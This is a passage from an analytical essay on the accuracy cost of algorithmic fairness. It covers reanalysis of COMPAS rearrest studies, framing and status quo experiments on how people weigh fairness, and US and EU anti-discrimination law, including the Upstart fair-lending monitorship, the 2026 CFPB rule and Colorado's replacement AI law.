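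Label bias is a good reason to distrust a measured cost of fairness, but only evidence about the direction and size of the errors can show whether the true cost is lower. If the lower band truly repaid at 45 percent, equal approval rates would still cost 1 point, and the cost would disappear only at 50 percent. If the errors ran the other way and the true figure were 30 percent, the cost would be 4 points instead of 2.

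The property tax study has a similar problem. It treats the sale price as a home's true value, but it cites an estimate that appraisers value homes in majority-black neighbourhoods up to 23 percent lower than comparable homes elsewhere. According to the study, more accurate assessments should still help these owners, because counties currently assess their homes above even those low prices.

### Rearrest and reoffending

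Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply the argument about labels to COMPAS. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, especially a violent one, but the records show only whether the police arrested the defendant again. They cite evidence that arrests depend partly on race. According to one survey, for example, black people make up an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of those arrested for drug offences.

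Their ordinary model widened the racial gap in the COMPAS ratings. The disparate impact ratio, which equals 1 when the groups fare the same, fell from 0.48 to 0.38.

When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai required statistical parity, their model's accuracy fell from 76.0 to 52.5 percent for black defendants, a relative loss of 30.93 percent, and from 81.9 to 78.2 percent for everyone else, a relative loss of 4.51 percent. These losses are much larger than those of Narla's COMPAS models. But in Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's view, the model became less accurate at predicting rearrest, not reoffending. If arrests overstate the risk of black defendants, a fairness requirement corrects that error, and unless it overcorrects, it doesn't reduce public safety.

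However, the article's appendix describes the outcome in this dataset as the COMPAS score, so the 30.93 percent appears to be a loss of agreement with COMPAS rather than of accuracy in predicting rearrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai used follow-up data to check predictions against rearrests, and the appendix gives the counts for 1,244 people.

The article defines a "positive" as a high-risk rating, but its conclusion treats a positive as a low-risk one, and only the second meaning fits these counts. Under the first, most defendants would have reoffended, and black defendants would have done so less often than others (58 percent compared with 71 percent). Under the second, the police rearrested 42 percent of black defendants and 29 percent of others. The results below use the second meaning.

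| | Ordinary model | Parity model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, black defendants | 72.6% | 59.4% |
| Accuracy, other defendants | 75.8% | 72.4% |
| People rated high risk but not rearrested | 90 | 3 |
| People rated low risk but rearrested | 231 | 421 |

The parity model rates about 98 percent of each group as low risk. It classifies 65.9 percent of all defendants correctly, while a rule that rated everyone as low risk would classify 64.5 percent correctly. Because this model achieves parity by giving nearly everyone the same rating, it is a poor test of how much accuracy must be given up for fairness.

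The counts also show how wrong the arrest records would have to be for the loss in accuracy to disappear. Compared with the ordinary model, the parity model gives a low-risk rating to 190 more people who were rearrested and 87 more who were not. It would be as accurate about reoffending only if at least 52 of those 190 people, more than a quarter, had committed no new offence and the other records were correct. Because nobody observes reoffending, the true number is unknown, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai can only infer their conclusion.

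The evidence about drugs suggests a different kind of error. If black people are a much larger share of those arrested than of drug users, many of the offenders missing from the arrest records are people of other races. Correcting the records would then mean rating more of them high-risk, but the parity model rates nearly all of them low-risk.

The argument is more plausible if the court cares only about violent crime, since many of the 190 rearrests were probably for other offenses. But a rule that rates everyone as low risk would then also look very accurate, like the classifier that predicts no traffic deaths.

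Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite, give a better example of how wrong labels can mislead. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch a larger share of crimes, and is less likely to offend in future, but may be more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses the neighbourhood will predict arrests better and crimes worse. This could apply to the neighbourhood data that Jabri studied, which widened the racial gap in COMPAS scores.

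A result in the appendix also supports a low cost, without any assumption about hidden crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai repeated the exercise with equalised odds instead of parity and describe the results as equivalent, but the cost was far smaller. By their counts, accuracy in predicting rearrest fell only from 76.5 to 75.9 percent. Among people who were not rearrested, the share rated high-risk fell from 27 to 8 percent for black defendants and from 10 to 3 percent for others, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 5. The model did not fully meet the criterion, because the groups still differed by about 21 points in the share of rearrested people who had not been rated high-risk.

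This small loss is the net result of two large changes. The fairer model wrongly rated 102 fewer people as high risk, but it gave a low-risk rating to 110 more people who were then rearrested. If a court weighted the two kinds of mistake differently, the change could be a substantial cost or a gain, depending on the weights.

Nobody can observe reoffending, so neither side can prove how many more crimes result from making a tool fairer, and the side that has to prove it is likely to lose. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that once someone has shown that a tool's results are discriminatory, the company that provides it should have to prove that the tool's labels and data are adequate.

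## Experiments on wording and on what people prefer

Cooper and Abrams's claim about the burden of justification is partly about readers, so an experiment could test it. Researchers could show two groups the same table of results for the lender's two rules. One group would read that equal approval rates cost 2 points of accuracy, and the other that the last 2 points of accuracy cost a 20-point gap in approval rates. Everyone would then say which rule the lender should use and which choice it should explain.

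A search of computer science preprints found no experiment like this, though one may exist in psychology journals, which the search did not cover. Kinney hoped to collect data on how people weigh accuracy against fairness, but such data would not show whether wording changes their preferences. The available evidence comes from surveys about algorithms and from experiments on other subjects that vary either what a loss is called or which option people start from.

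### One charge with two names

*Are consumption taxes really disliked more than equivalent costs* (Olsen, Kogler and colleagues, 2019) discusses the closest experiment, which Hardisty, Johnson and Weber published in 2010. Americans recruited online chose between identical products, one of which cost more because it included a charge to pay for reducing carbon dioxide. For example, a return flight from New York to Los Angeles cost $345 without the charge and $352 with it. Some participants read that the charge was a carbon tax, and others read that it was a carbon offset.

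In the first version, with 245 people, the two groups also read slightly different reasons for the charge. The second version, with 337 people, changed only the word. These are the shares who chose the more expensive ticket in the second version:

| | "Offset" | "Tax" |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 64% | 62% |
| Independents | 63% | 37% |
| Republicans | 58% | 26% |

Hardisty and colleagues explain this by the order in which reasons come to mind. In their theory, people first look for reasons to choose the option that sounds more attractive, which then makes it harder to think of reasons for the other. To test this, they had participants type their thoughts one at a time before choosing, and afterwards mark which ticket each thought supported. Republicans who read "tax" tended to begin with reasons for the cheaper ticket, while most other people began with reasons for the more expensive one.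 The order and balance of these thoughts accounted for about half of the variation in choices.

A third experiment, with 316 people, told participants which ticket to give reasons for first. When the order was the natural one, Republicans again avoided the tax. When it was reversed, the difference between the parties disappeared. But only 46 percent of the Republicans told to start with reasons for paying the tax did so, and the main analysis excluded the rest. Those who complied may have disliked the tax less to begin with, so the evidence that the order of thoughts causes the choice is weaker than the evidence that the label matters.

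If people think about algorithms in the same way, the phrase "cost of fairness" could lead some readers to look first for reasons to keep the accurate rule. Cooper and Abrams suggest something similar, but the experimenters asked participants which product they would choose and whether the charge should be compulsory, not which choice needed a defence.

The cheaper ticket was also the baseline under both names, since a tax and an offset both add to its price. The experiment is therefore more like a test of "cost of fairness" against a friendlier name for the same loss than a test of it against "cost of accuracy". The choice of word also made almost no difference to Democrats. Similarly, "cost of fairness" might have little effect on readers who already care a great deal about fairness, and mainly affect those who are undecided or sceptical.

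A label can also change people's choices because they infer facts from it. Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments*, found that Americans prefer taxes on producers to taxes on consumers even when the environmental effect is the same, and that this preference reflects what they expect to happen to their electricity bills. A reader might likewise infer from "the cost of fairness" that the accurate rule is the one in use. If that inference is wrong, a sentence stating which rule is in use might be enough to correct it.

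Hardisty and colleagues found the label effect more than once, but they ran all of those experiments themselves. EDF (2019), an environmental organisation, describes a later study of airline tickets that also varied who paid the charge. Participants liked offsets charged to fuel producers best, but they were also willing to pay taxes charged to travellers.

Some related findings have not held up. Stanley, Klas and colleagues ran two large replications of a finding that people on the political right become more concerned about the environment when they compare it with the past instead of the future, and found only limited evidence for it (*The effects of a temporal framing manipulation on environmentalism*). Voit and colleagues (2026) could not replicate *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, a study of environmental appeals phrased in terms of conservative values. Neither result refutes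 the experiment on taxes and offsets, but both are reasons not to assume that rewording will have a large effect in a new setting.

### Starting from opposite ends

Other experiments have kept the options the same and changed which one people already have. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave people imaginary decisions in two versions. One version listed the options neutrally, and the other presented one of them as the current arrangement. In a question about job offers from several colleges, for example, some participants read that they already worked at one of the colleges. People chose an option most often when it was the current arrangement, less often when the list was neutral, and least often when another option was the current arrangement.

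Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of these decisions with two groups of Americans, 311 and 316 people, after registering their plans. They found the effect again in the questions about dividing a budget, choosing investments and choosing a college job, but did not find substantial support for it in a question about the colour of a car.

One of the real decisions that Xiao and colleagues describe closely resembles approaching the same trade-off curve from opposite ends. In the early 1990s, drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania could choose between cheaper car insurance with a limited right to sue and more expensive insurance with the full right. In Pennsylvania, the full right was the default, and 75 percent of drivers kept it rather than give it up to save money. In New Jersey, where the limited right was the default, only 20 percent paid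 extra for the full right. Presumably, drivers in the two states did not differ enough in how much they valued the right to sue to explain this gap.

One explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose a manager at the lender values 2 points of accuracy and a 20-point reduction in the gap equally as gains, but counts any loss double. Starting from the most accurate rule, the manager sees a move to equal approval rates as a loss of 2 units for a gain of 1, and rejects it. Starting from equal approval rates, the same manager rejects the most accurate rule for the same reason.

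Some people may have good reasons to keep what they have, since switching has costs and the familiar option has at least been tried. Samuelson and Zeckhauser told participants to ignore switching costs and still found a preference for the status quo, but a participant who imagines working at a college may also imagine knowing its staff. These experiments do not show whether it is reasonable to favour the status quo, which is a philosophical question.

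These experiments support part of Cooper and Abrams's argument, because they show that the starting point can decide a choice between otherwise identical options. But the people in these studies knew which option they already had. When a paper calculates the cost of fairness for a classifier that nobody uses yet, it has a baseline to compare against but no status quo. The experiments apply more directly when researchers call the accurate model "typical", as Rahman and colleagues do, or when an organisation already uses it. Where the fair rule is already in force, as with landing slots at American airports, the same bias towards the status quo would protect fairness.

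### When fixing a bias makes an algorithm less accurate

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 American adults, each about algorithms used in one of four settings: health insurance, hiring, mortgages or prison sentences. About half, or roughly a hundred people per setting, answered a question on accuracy and fairness.

In the mortgage version, a company discovers that its algorithm offers brunettes lower interest rates, even when they are high-risk borrowers. The company modifies the algorithm to fix this, but "a side effect" is that some low-risk applicants get rates that are too high. Participants then chose among four versions of the algorithm, ranging from one that strongly favours brunettes but otherwise gives correct rates to one that does not favour brunettes but gives "highly incorrect" rates. Favouritism decreases and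 error increases from each version to the next.

Most participants chose one of the two more accurate versions: 80 percent in the prison setting, 78 percent for insurance, 75 percent for mortgages and 68 percent for hiring. The most accurate version was the most popular choice in every setting, though its lead in hiring could have been due to chance.

The survey started with the biased but accurate algorithm and presented the loss of accuracy as a consequence of making it fair, which is effectively the cost-of-fairness wording. But Bosri and colleagues also called the bias an "issue" with the algorithm, and before asking for a choice they had every participant describe how fixing it could benefit everyone. If Hardisty and colleagues are right that the reasons people list first carry more weight, describing these benefits first should have helped the fairer versions. The survey used only one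 wording, so nobody can tell how much either feature mattered.

The same participants answered other questions with the same starting point but different side effects, which helps to separate the wording from what was at stake. These are the shares who chose one of the two fairer versions:

| Side effect of fixing the bias | Prison | Hiring | Mortgages | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect results | 20% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
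| Employees can manipulate the algorithm | 40% | 51% | 33% | 45% |
| The number of women in the training data becomes known | 73% | 67% | 43% | 44% |

Wording alone does not decide what people prefer, since support for fairness in the prison setting ranges from 20 to 73 percent. In the last row, most people in the mortgage and insurance settings would rather keep a good deal of favouritism than reveal how many women are in a dataset. This is odd, because revealing that number sounds almost harmless. Some worried that companies could use it for profiling. Others may not have cared much about an advantage for brunettes, or may have wanted a strong reason before changing an existing algorithm.

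Bosri and colleagues used hair colour so that participants would not bring in their views about race, and the word "favoring" so that they would not feel pressed to give the socially acceptable answer. They acknowledge that other wordings might have produced different answers. One participant thought that "favoring one group is better than marginalizing the group", although a lender that favours brunettes treats everyone else worse. The wording may well have made accuracy more appealing to participants, because the description of the side effect identifies the low-risk applicants who would pay too much, while the description of the bias mentions only the people who gain from it.

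The choice was also harsher than most real ones. To end the favouritism, participants had to accept "highly incorrect" prison sentences or interest rates, while in many of the studies of real data accuracy fell by a few percentage points. Someone could sensibly refuse the larger loss and accept the smaller one. Many participants who chose accuracy also did so because they thought it unfair to give anyone a wrong result. They were disagreeing about what fairness is more than demanding a justification for it.

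Bosri and colleagues cite *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (Srivastava, Heidari and Krause, 2019) as evidence that people put accuracy first in medical decisions. That study mainly aimed to find which mathematical definition of fairness comes closest to ordinary people's idea of it. Srivastava and colleagues say that their tests compared pairs of models with similar accuracy, and they leave the role of accuracy to future work. These comparisons had no accurate starting point and no loss of accuracy to describe, so they reveal little about how people would trade accuracy against fairness.

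The baseline can be current practice instead of a model. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) asked some participants how fair hiring or bail decisions in their country are now, and asked all participants how fair those decisions would be if a given algorithm were used. Employers and courts often face this comparison.

### More applicants or more Spanish speakers

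Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) found much more support for fairness in a survey about a welfare programme, reported in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*. They studied GetCalFresh, which helps Californians apply for food assistance and finds many of them through online advertising. In San Diego County, 23 percent of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish at home, but only about 7 percent of the applicants who came through the service's usual advertising did. Advertisements aimed at Spanish speakers cost more per applicant, so reaching more Spanish speakers means reaching fewer people in total.

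The trade-off here is between fairness and the number of people who apply, rather than accuracy, but it has the same form. In one version, spending the whole daily budget on English advertisements brings in 36 English speakers and 3 Spanish speakers. Spending it all on Spanish advertisements brings in 7 English speakers and 13 Spanish speakers. Splitting the budget so that 23 percent of the people are Spanish speakers would bring in about 31 people a day, including about 7 Spanish speakers, compared with 39 and 3 from English advertisements alone.

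Koenecke and colleagues showed 1,532 Democrats and Republicans every possible pair of six such options. About 630 of these people saw trade-offs based on real advertising costs. The results, adjusted to match the US population, suggest that 27 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans preferred the option with the most applicants in the version above. The figures were almost the same in a version where Spanish speakers were cheaper to reach. Most people in both parties were therefore willing to give up some applicants to include more Spanish speakers.

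Koenecke and colleagues didn't label any option as the current one, and they showed participants the loss as numbers of people in each language group. This description is about as even-handed as possible, except that they also told participants that 23 percent of the county's poor residents mainly speak Spanish. That figure gave participants a target for fairness, but they had no comparable target for the total.

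The result also depends on who counted as willing to make a sacrifice, which was anyone who preferred one of the five options, out of six, that did not have the most applicants. Much of the support was for a compromise. In direct comparisons between the most efficient option and the one closest to 23 percent, 58 percent of Republicans and 37 percent of Democrats chose the most efficient one when Spanish speakers were expensive to reach.

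The answers changed when Koenecke and colleagues asked about individuals, giving participants a choice between recruiting one Spanish speaker and recruiting six English speakers (three in the cheaper version). A majority in both parties now chose the English speakers. Since the same people had just accepted a similar sacrifice, this is the closest that research on algorithms has come to showing that the description of a trade-off affects the answer.

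But this does not test wording alone. In the figures given for the expensive version, moving the whole budget from English to Spanish advertisements gains 10 Spanish speakers and loses 29 English speakers, or about three lost for each one gained, not six. Some people may have refused the six-for-one exchange simply because it was worse. The question about individuals also leaves out the makeup of the whole group, which is what someone who wants a fair share for Spanish speakers cares about.

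Koenecke and colleagues give a similar reason for distrusting it. Someone who assigned a fixed value to each English speaker and each Spanish speaker would always prefer one end of the range, like the lender who subtracts a fixed multiple of the gap from its accuracy. Many participants preferred a point in the middle, so the value they placed on reaching one more Spanish speaker presumably depended on how many the service already reached.

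Participants also read two opposing opinions, one for recruiting the most people and one for coming closest to 23 percent, and said which was nearer their own. Both imaginary speakers gave reasons and called their own choice fair, so neither side alone had to justify itself. The share who sided with efficiency was only slightly higher than the share who had earlier preferred the most efficient option. This suggests that many people had a fairly stable view, at least after working through 15 comparisons.

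The two surveys differ in too many ways besides wording to show that people choose accuracy when its loss is described as a side effect, and fairness when they are just given the numbers. A wrong prison sentence is worse than a missed advertisement, Spanish speakers have a better claim to help than brunettes, and "highly incorrect" could mean almost anything.

### Engineers, judges and regulators

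Most of these participants were members of the public answering online questions about cases in which they had nothing at stake. Meier, Davis and Xu (2023) conclude in *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* that the public's judgements about such matters are generally intuitive and involve no explicit trade-offs, and that how people receive information is likely to affect how well they judge. An engineer who compares 50 models on a graph, or a regulator who spends a month on a file, has more opportunity to notice that the same loss can be described in two ways.

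Expertise only partly protects people from these effects. Hardisty and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people viewed a medical procedure more favourably when they read its survival rate instead of its death rate. One of these experiments included physicians. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also studied the health insurance and pension funds that university staff chose in real life. The staff were well educated and had their own money at stake, yet many kept what they already had. Some may never have looked at the alternatives, though, which is a different problem from being misled by wording.

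Numbers help less if they are already measured against the usual baseline. A table that lists only "accuracy lost" for each fairer model is precise, but an engineer has to work out the fairness lost by the most accurate model from other columns, if the table has them. Professionals also see the phrase repeatedly over years, unlike participants in an experiment, who see a label once. Repetition could make the usual baseline feel natural, or it could turn "cost of fairness" into a technical term whose literal meaning nobody thinks about, like "price of anarchy". The experiments described here don't show which happens.

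Judges and regulators usually have to write down their reasons, and the other side can challenge them, so someone has an incentive to point out the loss that the first description omitted. An engineer who chooses a model before anyone outside the company has seen it may face no such opponent. If wording affects professionals' decisions, it is therefore more likely to affect the engineer's.

The survey on food assistance influenced a real decision. GetCalFresh changed its advertising budget to recruit more Spanish speakers, roughly in line with their share of the poor population, and accepted that it would get fewer applicants in total. Its managers had seen the options as numbers of people, together with evidence of what the public preferred. Their decision shows that an organisation can accept such a loss when it sees both what it gains and what it gives up. It does not show whether they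 would have decided differently if someone had called the loss the cost of fairness.

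## Legal and organisational rules that assign the burden

A court can order one side to give reasons and rule against it if those reasons are too weak, whereas a phrase in a research paper can at most influence whom readers expect to give reasons. Sidgwick thought a burden of proof needs the kind of authority a court has.

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. It includes using that characteristic, or a close stand-in for it, as an input to a credit model. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. The Supreme Court first allowed disparate impact claims in 1971, in the employment case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* It allowed them in housing in 2015, according to *Equal Credit Opportunity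 Act (Regulation B)* (2026) by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of lenders.

### Three questions in a disparate impact case

In *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model*, the law firm Relman Colfax (2024) sets out the questions that decide such a case. The last column applies them to the lender from the earlier example.

| Question | Who has to prove the answer | The lender |
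|---|---|---|
| Does the practice harm a protected group disproportionately? | The plaintiff | It approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.67 |
| Does the practice serve a legitimate business need? | The defendant | It can show that its rule predicts repayment well |
| Would another practice serve that need with less harm? | The plaintiff | The plaintiff has to propose a fairer rule and show that it works well enough |

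Once a plaintiff has shown a disparity, the defendant must prove that its model is "necessary to achieve one or more substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests". The defendant therefore has to give the kind of justification that Cooper and Abrams complain nobody asks of those who favour accuracy. A lender can probably do this without much trouble. Relman Colfax expects courts to accept accurate prediction of default as a legitimate interest, although the law on what else counts is unsettled and some people argue for a narrow reading.

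The burden then returns to the plaintiff, who has to offer a "less discriminatory alternative". Suppose the plaintiff proposes that the lender approve 8 more people in group B, which would raise the ratio of approval rates to 0.8 and lower accuracy from 75 to 74.2 percent. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* describes the alternative as one that would serve the firm's goals "equally well", so the plaintiff would probably lose because the proposal is less accurate. Relman Colfax write that the alternative must "reasonably" achieve those goals, and the plaintiff might win under that standard.

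The proposal's second problem is that it picks people by group. With few exceptions, US lenders may not use race as a variable in a credit model, so the plaintiff needs a rule that ignores it. If the lender approved about 29 of the 100 people in the lower bands without looking at their group, the ratio would again be 0.8, but accuracy would fall to about 72.1 percent, and the cost of fairness would be 2.9 points instead of 0.8. A real model has many more variables to adjust, so there may be a way to narrow the gap that loses less accuracy. Still, a trade-off curve that relies on group membership includes rules that a US lender can't lawfully use, and it may understate the cost of fairness in practice.

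### A duty to look for alternatives

A plaintiff usually has to build a fairer model to prove that one exists, but the company has the data. Black and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the company should have to do the search. Their argument starts from model multiplicity, where many models are equally accurate. A company can hardly call its own model "necessary" if a fairer one would predict just as well.

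They propose two changes. Courts would require a defendant to prove, as part of justifying its model, that it made a reasonable search for alternatives. New regulations would also require companies to search before they use a model in areas such as employment, housing and credit. The first change keeps the three questions in the same order, but a company that never searched would fail at the second question.

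By late 2024, several federal and state agencies had told firms to search for less discriminatory alternatives, according to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*. Patrice Ficklin, who led the CFPB's fair lending office, called rigorous searches "a critical component of fair lending compliance management".

One difficulty is deciding when a search has been reasonable. Islam and colleagues found that they could improve fairness further without losing accuracy by using 960 networks instead of 10, and a company could always train more.

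Others object to the search itself, because a developer who compares models by their effect on each race and then picks one partly for that effect is taking race into account. The CFPB gave this as a reason for ending disparate impact claims in lending. Critics replied that the agency had no examples of lenders acting improperly to avoid liability.

The proposal is strongest where the fairer model is equally accurate. If a company searches and finds only fairer models that are slightly less accurate, it still needs to know whether it must adopt one. Upstart, an American lending company, spent years on this question.

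### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart uses machine learning to decide who gets a consumer loan and at what price. Its model uses information about applicants' education as well as the usual credit data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve minority students. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, agreed to let Relman Colfax examine the model as a neutral monitor. The firm published four reports, the last in March 2024.

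Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and started grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted those incomes so that minority-serving colleges and other colleges had the same average. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn 10 percent more than the average for such colleges now counts as 10 percent above average overall.

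Relman Colfax, the monitor, found no sign that any single variable was standing in for race, but Upstart's model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate. Upstart called such disparities "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" (National Mortgage News, *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*). The monitor treated the disparity as a reason to look for alternatives. It did not consider this proof of a violation, because in its experience it was "not unusual" for a credit model to produce a disparity for at least one group.

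The monitor assumed that Upstart could show a business need for its model, because judging this was outside the scope of the work, but the alternatives had to meet several conditions. They could not perform meaningfully worse than the existing model, which the reports call the "Baseline", or fail the usual checks on a model's reliability. They also could not create significant new disparities for other groups, make existing ones significantly worse, or predict risk much less accurately for some groups.

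The two sides disagreed about what "meaningfully worse" means. Suppose the existing model scores 75 percent on a test, and its true performance probably lies between 74 and 76 percent. A fairer model scores 74.5 percent.

- The monitor would check whether 74.5 falls within the existing model's likely range. It does, so the monitor would presume that the fairer model meets the business need equally well.
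- Upstart would compare the two models directly. Because both face the same easy and hard cases, chance affects them in similar ways, and the difference might be known to lie between 0.3 and 0.7 points. Upstart would conclude that the fairer model really is worse.

Both calculations can be correct. Upstart's is the better way to find out whether a difference exists, but the monitor wanted to know whether the difference was large enough to matter to the business. The monitor's range is an awkward measure of that. If the range mainly reflects how much data the lender has, it will shrink as the data grow, and so will the loss the lender is expected to accept, even though the lender's business needs haven't changed.

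The monitor had a better argument, based on how lenders treat their own models. Some lenders accept a drop in performance of, say, 5 percent between development data and later data before they rebuild a model, and they apply the same limit to fairer alternatives. A lender that accepts a drop of this size in routine checks can't plausibly call it unacceptable when the reason is fairness.

Upstart answered that this may suit a bank but not a technology company whose business depends on offering the most accurate predictions possible. Its money comes from lenders and investors who care a lot about accuracy. The monitor's estimates of the business effects were mixed. An alternative model was practically indistinguishable from the existing one at predicting default alone, but not at predicting default and early repayment together. Adopting it would probably have benefited Upstart directly, but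 its effects on lenders and investors might have hurt Upstart in turn.

Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart and require a fairer model to be as accurate as the existing one. They also thought that a court or regulator might require a larger sacrifice of accuracy than they had. Their main worry about a strict rule was that a company following it will "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model. The existing model was trained to do as well as possible on one measure, so nearly any alternative will do slightly worse on it. The company's searches for fairer models then risk becoming "window-dressing".

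Here a company applied the usual baseline of fairness research, though nobody needed the phrase "cost of fairness" to do so. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's test, the two sides never agreed, and no court ruled on the dispute.

Upstart accepted nearly all the other recommendations. It now tests for disparities before every update and looks for alternatives whenever a group's approval rate is less than 90 percent of the comparison group's. But it generally reserves its newest search technique for ratios below 80 percent, citing operational costs. It also told the monitor that its own approach can reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

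### Federal policy since 2025

The monitor asked regulators to explain how much performance an alternative may lose. Federal policy has since turned against disparate impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate this liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that the order directs agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. The order can't overturn the Supreme Court's rulings on employment and housing, so people can still bring disparate impact claims in those areas themselves.

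The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers disparate impact in lending. The act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, and from 1977 its implementing regulation referred to an "effects test", meaning disparate impact. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a rule, with an effective date of 21 July 2026, that removed the test and stated that the act does not recognise it.

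The CFPB's main reason was the wording of the credit act. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, which describes an effect. The CFPB found no such language in the credit act and concluded that the regulation had relied only on congressional committee reports. It also worried that lenders might consider race to avoid liability, or give up cheaper and more innovative methods because they could not predict the effect on each group.

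Supporters added that lenders already have a strong incentive to lend to anyone who will repay, and that the ban on disparate treatment still covers a lender who deliberately uses a stand-in for race. Some argued that the threat of liability pushes lenders towards racial balancing, which the Constitution forbids.

The point about incentives is only partly convincing. A lender has a reason to find good borrowers it has overlooked, but if a less discriminatory alternative is equally profitable, the lender has no financial reason to choose it.

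Most of the roughly 64,500 comments came from individuals, and a majority of all comments opposed the change. Critics pointed out that the act requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. They also argued that intent is hard to prove, particularly when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replied to policy objections that "policy cannot override the law".

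If the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is right, a lender doesn't have to justify an unintended gap between groups under the act, and judges never consider how much accuracy it should give up to reduce that gap. But *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) notes that courts may disagree. At least one federal appeals court has held that the act allows claims over unintended gaps. Mortgage lenders also remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, and many lenders to state laws, so one commenter expected banks' compliance work to change little.

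The same rule makes some fairness measures harder to adopt. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join a special purpose credit programme, a legal exception that lets lenders offer better terms to disadvantaged groups. During the monitorship, Upstart had suggested such a programme, which would have selected borrowers by neighbourhood, but the other parties declined to endorse it.

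### Colorado replaces its law

A 2024 Colorado act would have gone further than federal law by requiring companies that use AI for important decisions to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law mainly about informing people. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the change followed growing concern about overregulation, and a bipartisan committee of legislators recommended it.

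The old act was never enforced. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but in April a federal court blocked its enforcement while a lawsuit continued. The state's attorney general also confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports. A federal executive order challenging state AI laws had added to the uncertainty. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

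Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a lender that uses an algorithm to help decide on a loan must tell applicants so beforehand. If it turns someone down, it has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the algorithm played. The applicant has a right to have wrong personal data corrected, but not a prediction or score. The applicant can also ask a person to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

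The new law contains no general duty to prevent discrimination or look for a fairer model, so a company has to explain individual refusals but not justify a gap between groups. But Colorado's existing discrimination laws still apply, and the bill states that using an algorithm is no defence against them.

The person who reviews a decision must have the power to change it and must not "default to the system output". So when an applicant asks for a review, the algorithm's answer is not supposed to stand merely because nobody has given a good enough reason against it.

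Businesses have objected to the detailed rules that the attorney general is drafting. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, says that companies need at least twelve months after the final rules appear, and that the state should first publish an estimate of their compliance costs. The request for an estimate is reasonable, but an estimate of companies' costs alone would leave out what applicants lose if the rules are weaker or come later.

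### When a correction counts as a preference

European Union law also makes companies justify some disparities. A practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means. But a company that corrects a disparity may have to justify the correction too. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) argues that this depends on whether people regard the uncorrected algorithm as neutral.

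If they do, a correction looks like positive action, meaning special measures to make up for past disadvantage. EU law permits positive action but seldom requires it, and the EU's Court of Justice has been strict about measures that prefer one group. In *Kalanke*, the court ruled against an employer whose policy automatically favoured women over equally qualified men at pay levels where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall*, it accepted a similar policy that allowed exceptions for reasons specific to an individual man. In *Abrahamsson*, it rejected a university's policy of hiring a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

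Most fairness corrections would fail these tests. Suppose a hiring model scores a woman 0.90 and a man 0.92. An employer that lowers the threshold for women to equalise hiring rates automatically prefers people with lower scores. Weerts and colleagues suggest that an employer might be allowed to treat scores within 0.05 of each other as equal, and prefer the underrepresented group only among those candidates. Even then, someone would have to be able to make exceptions.

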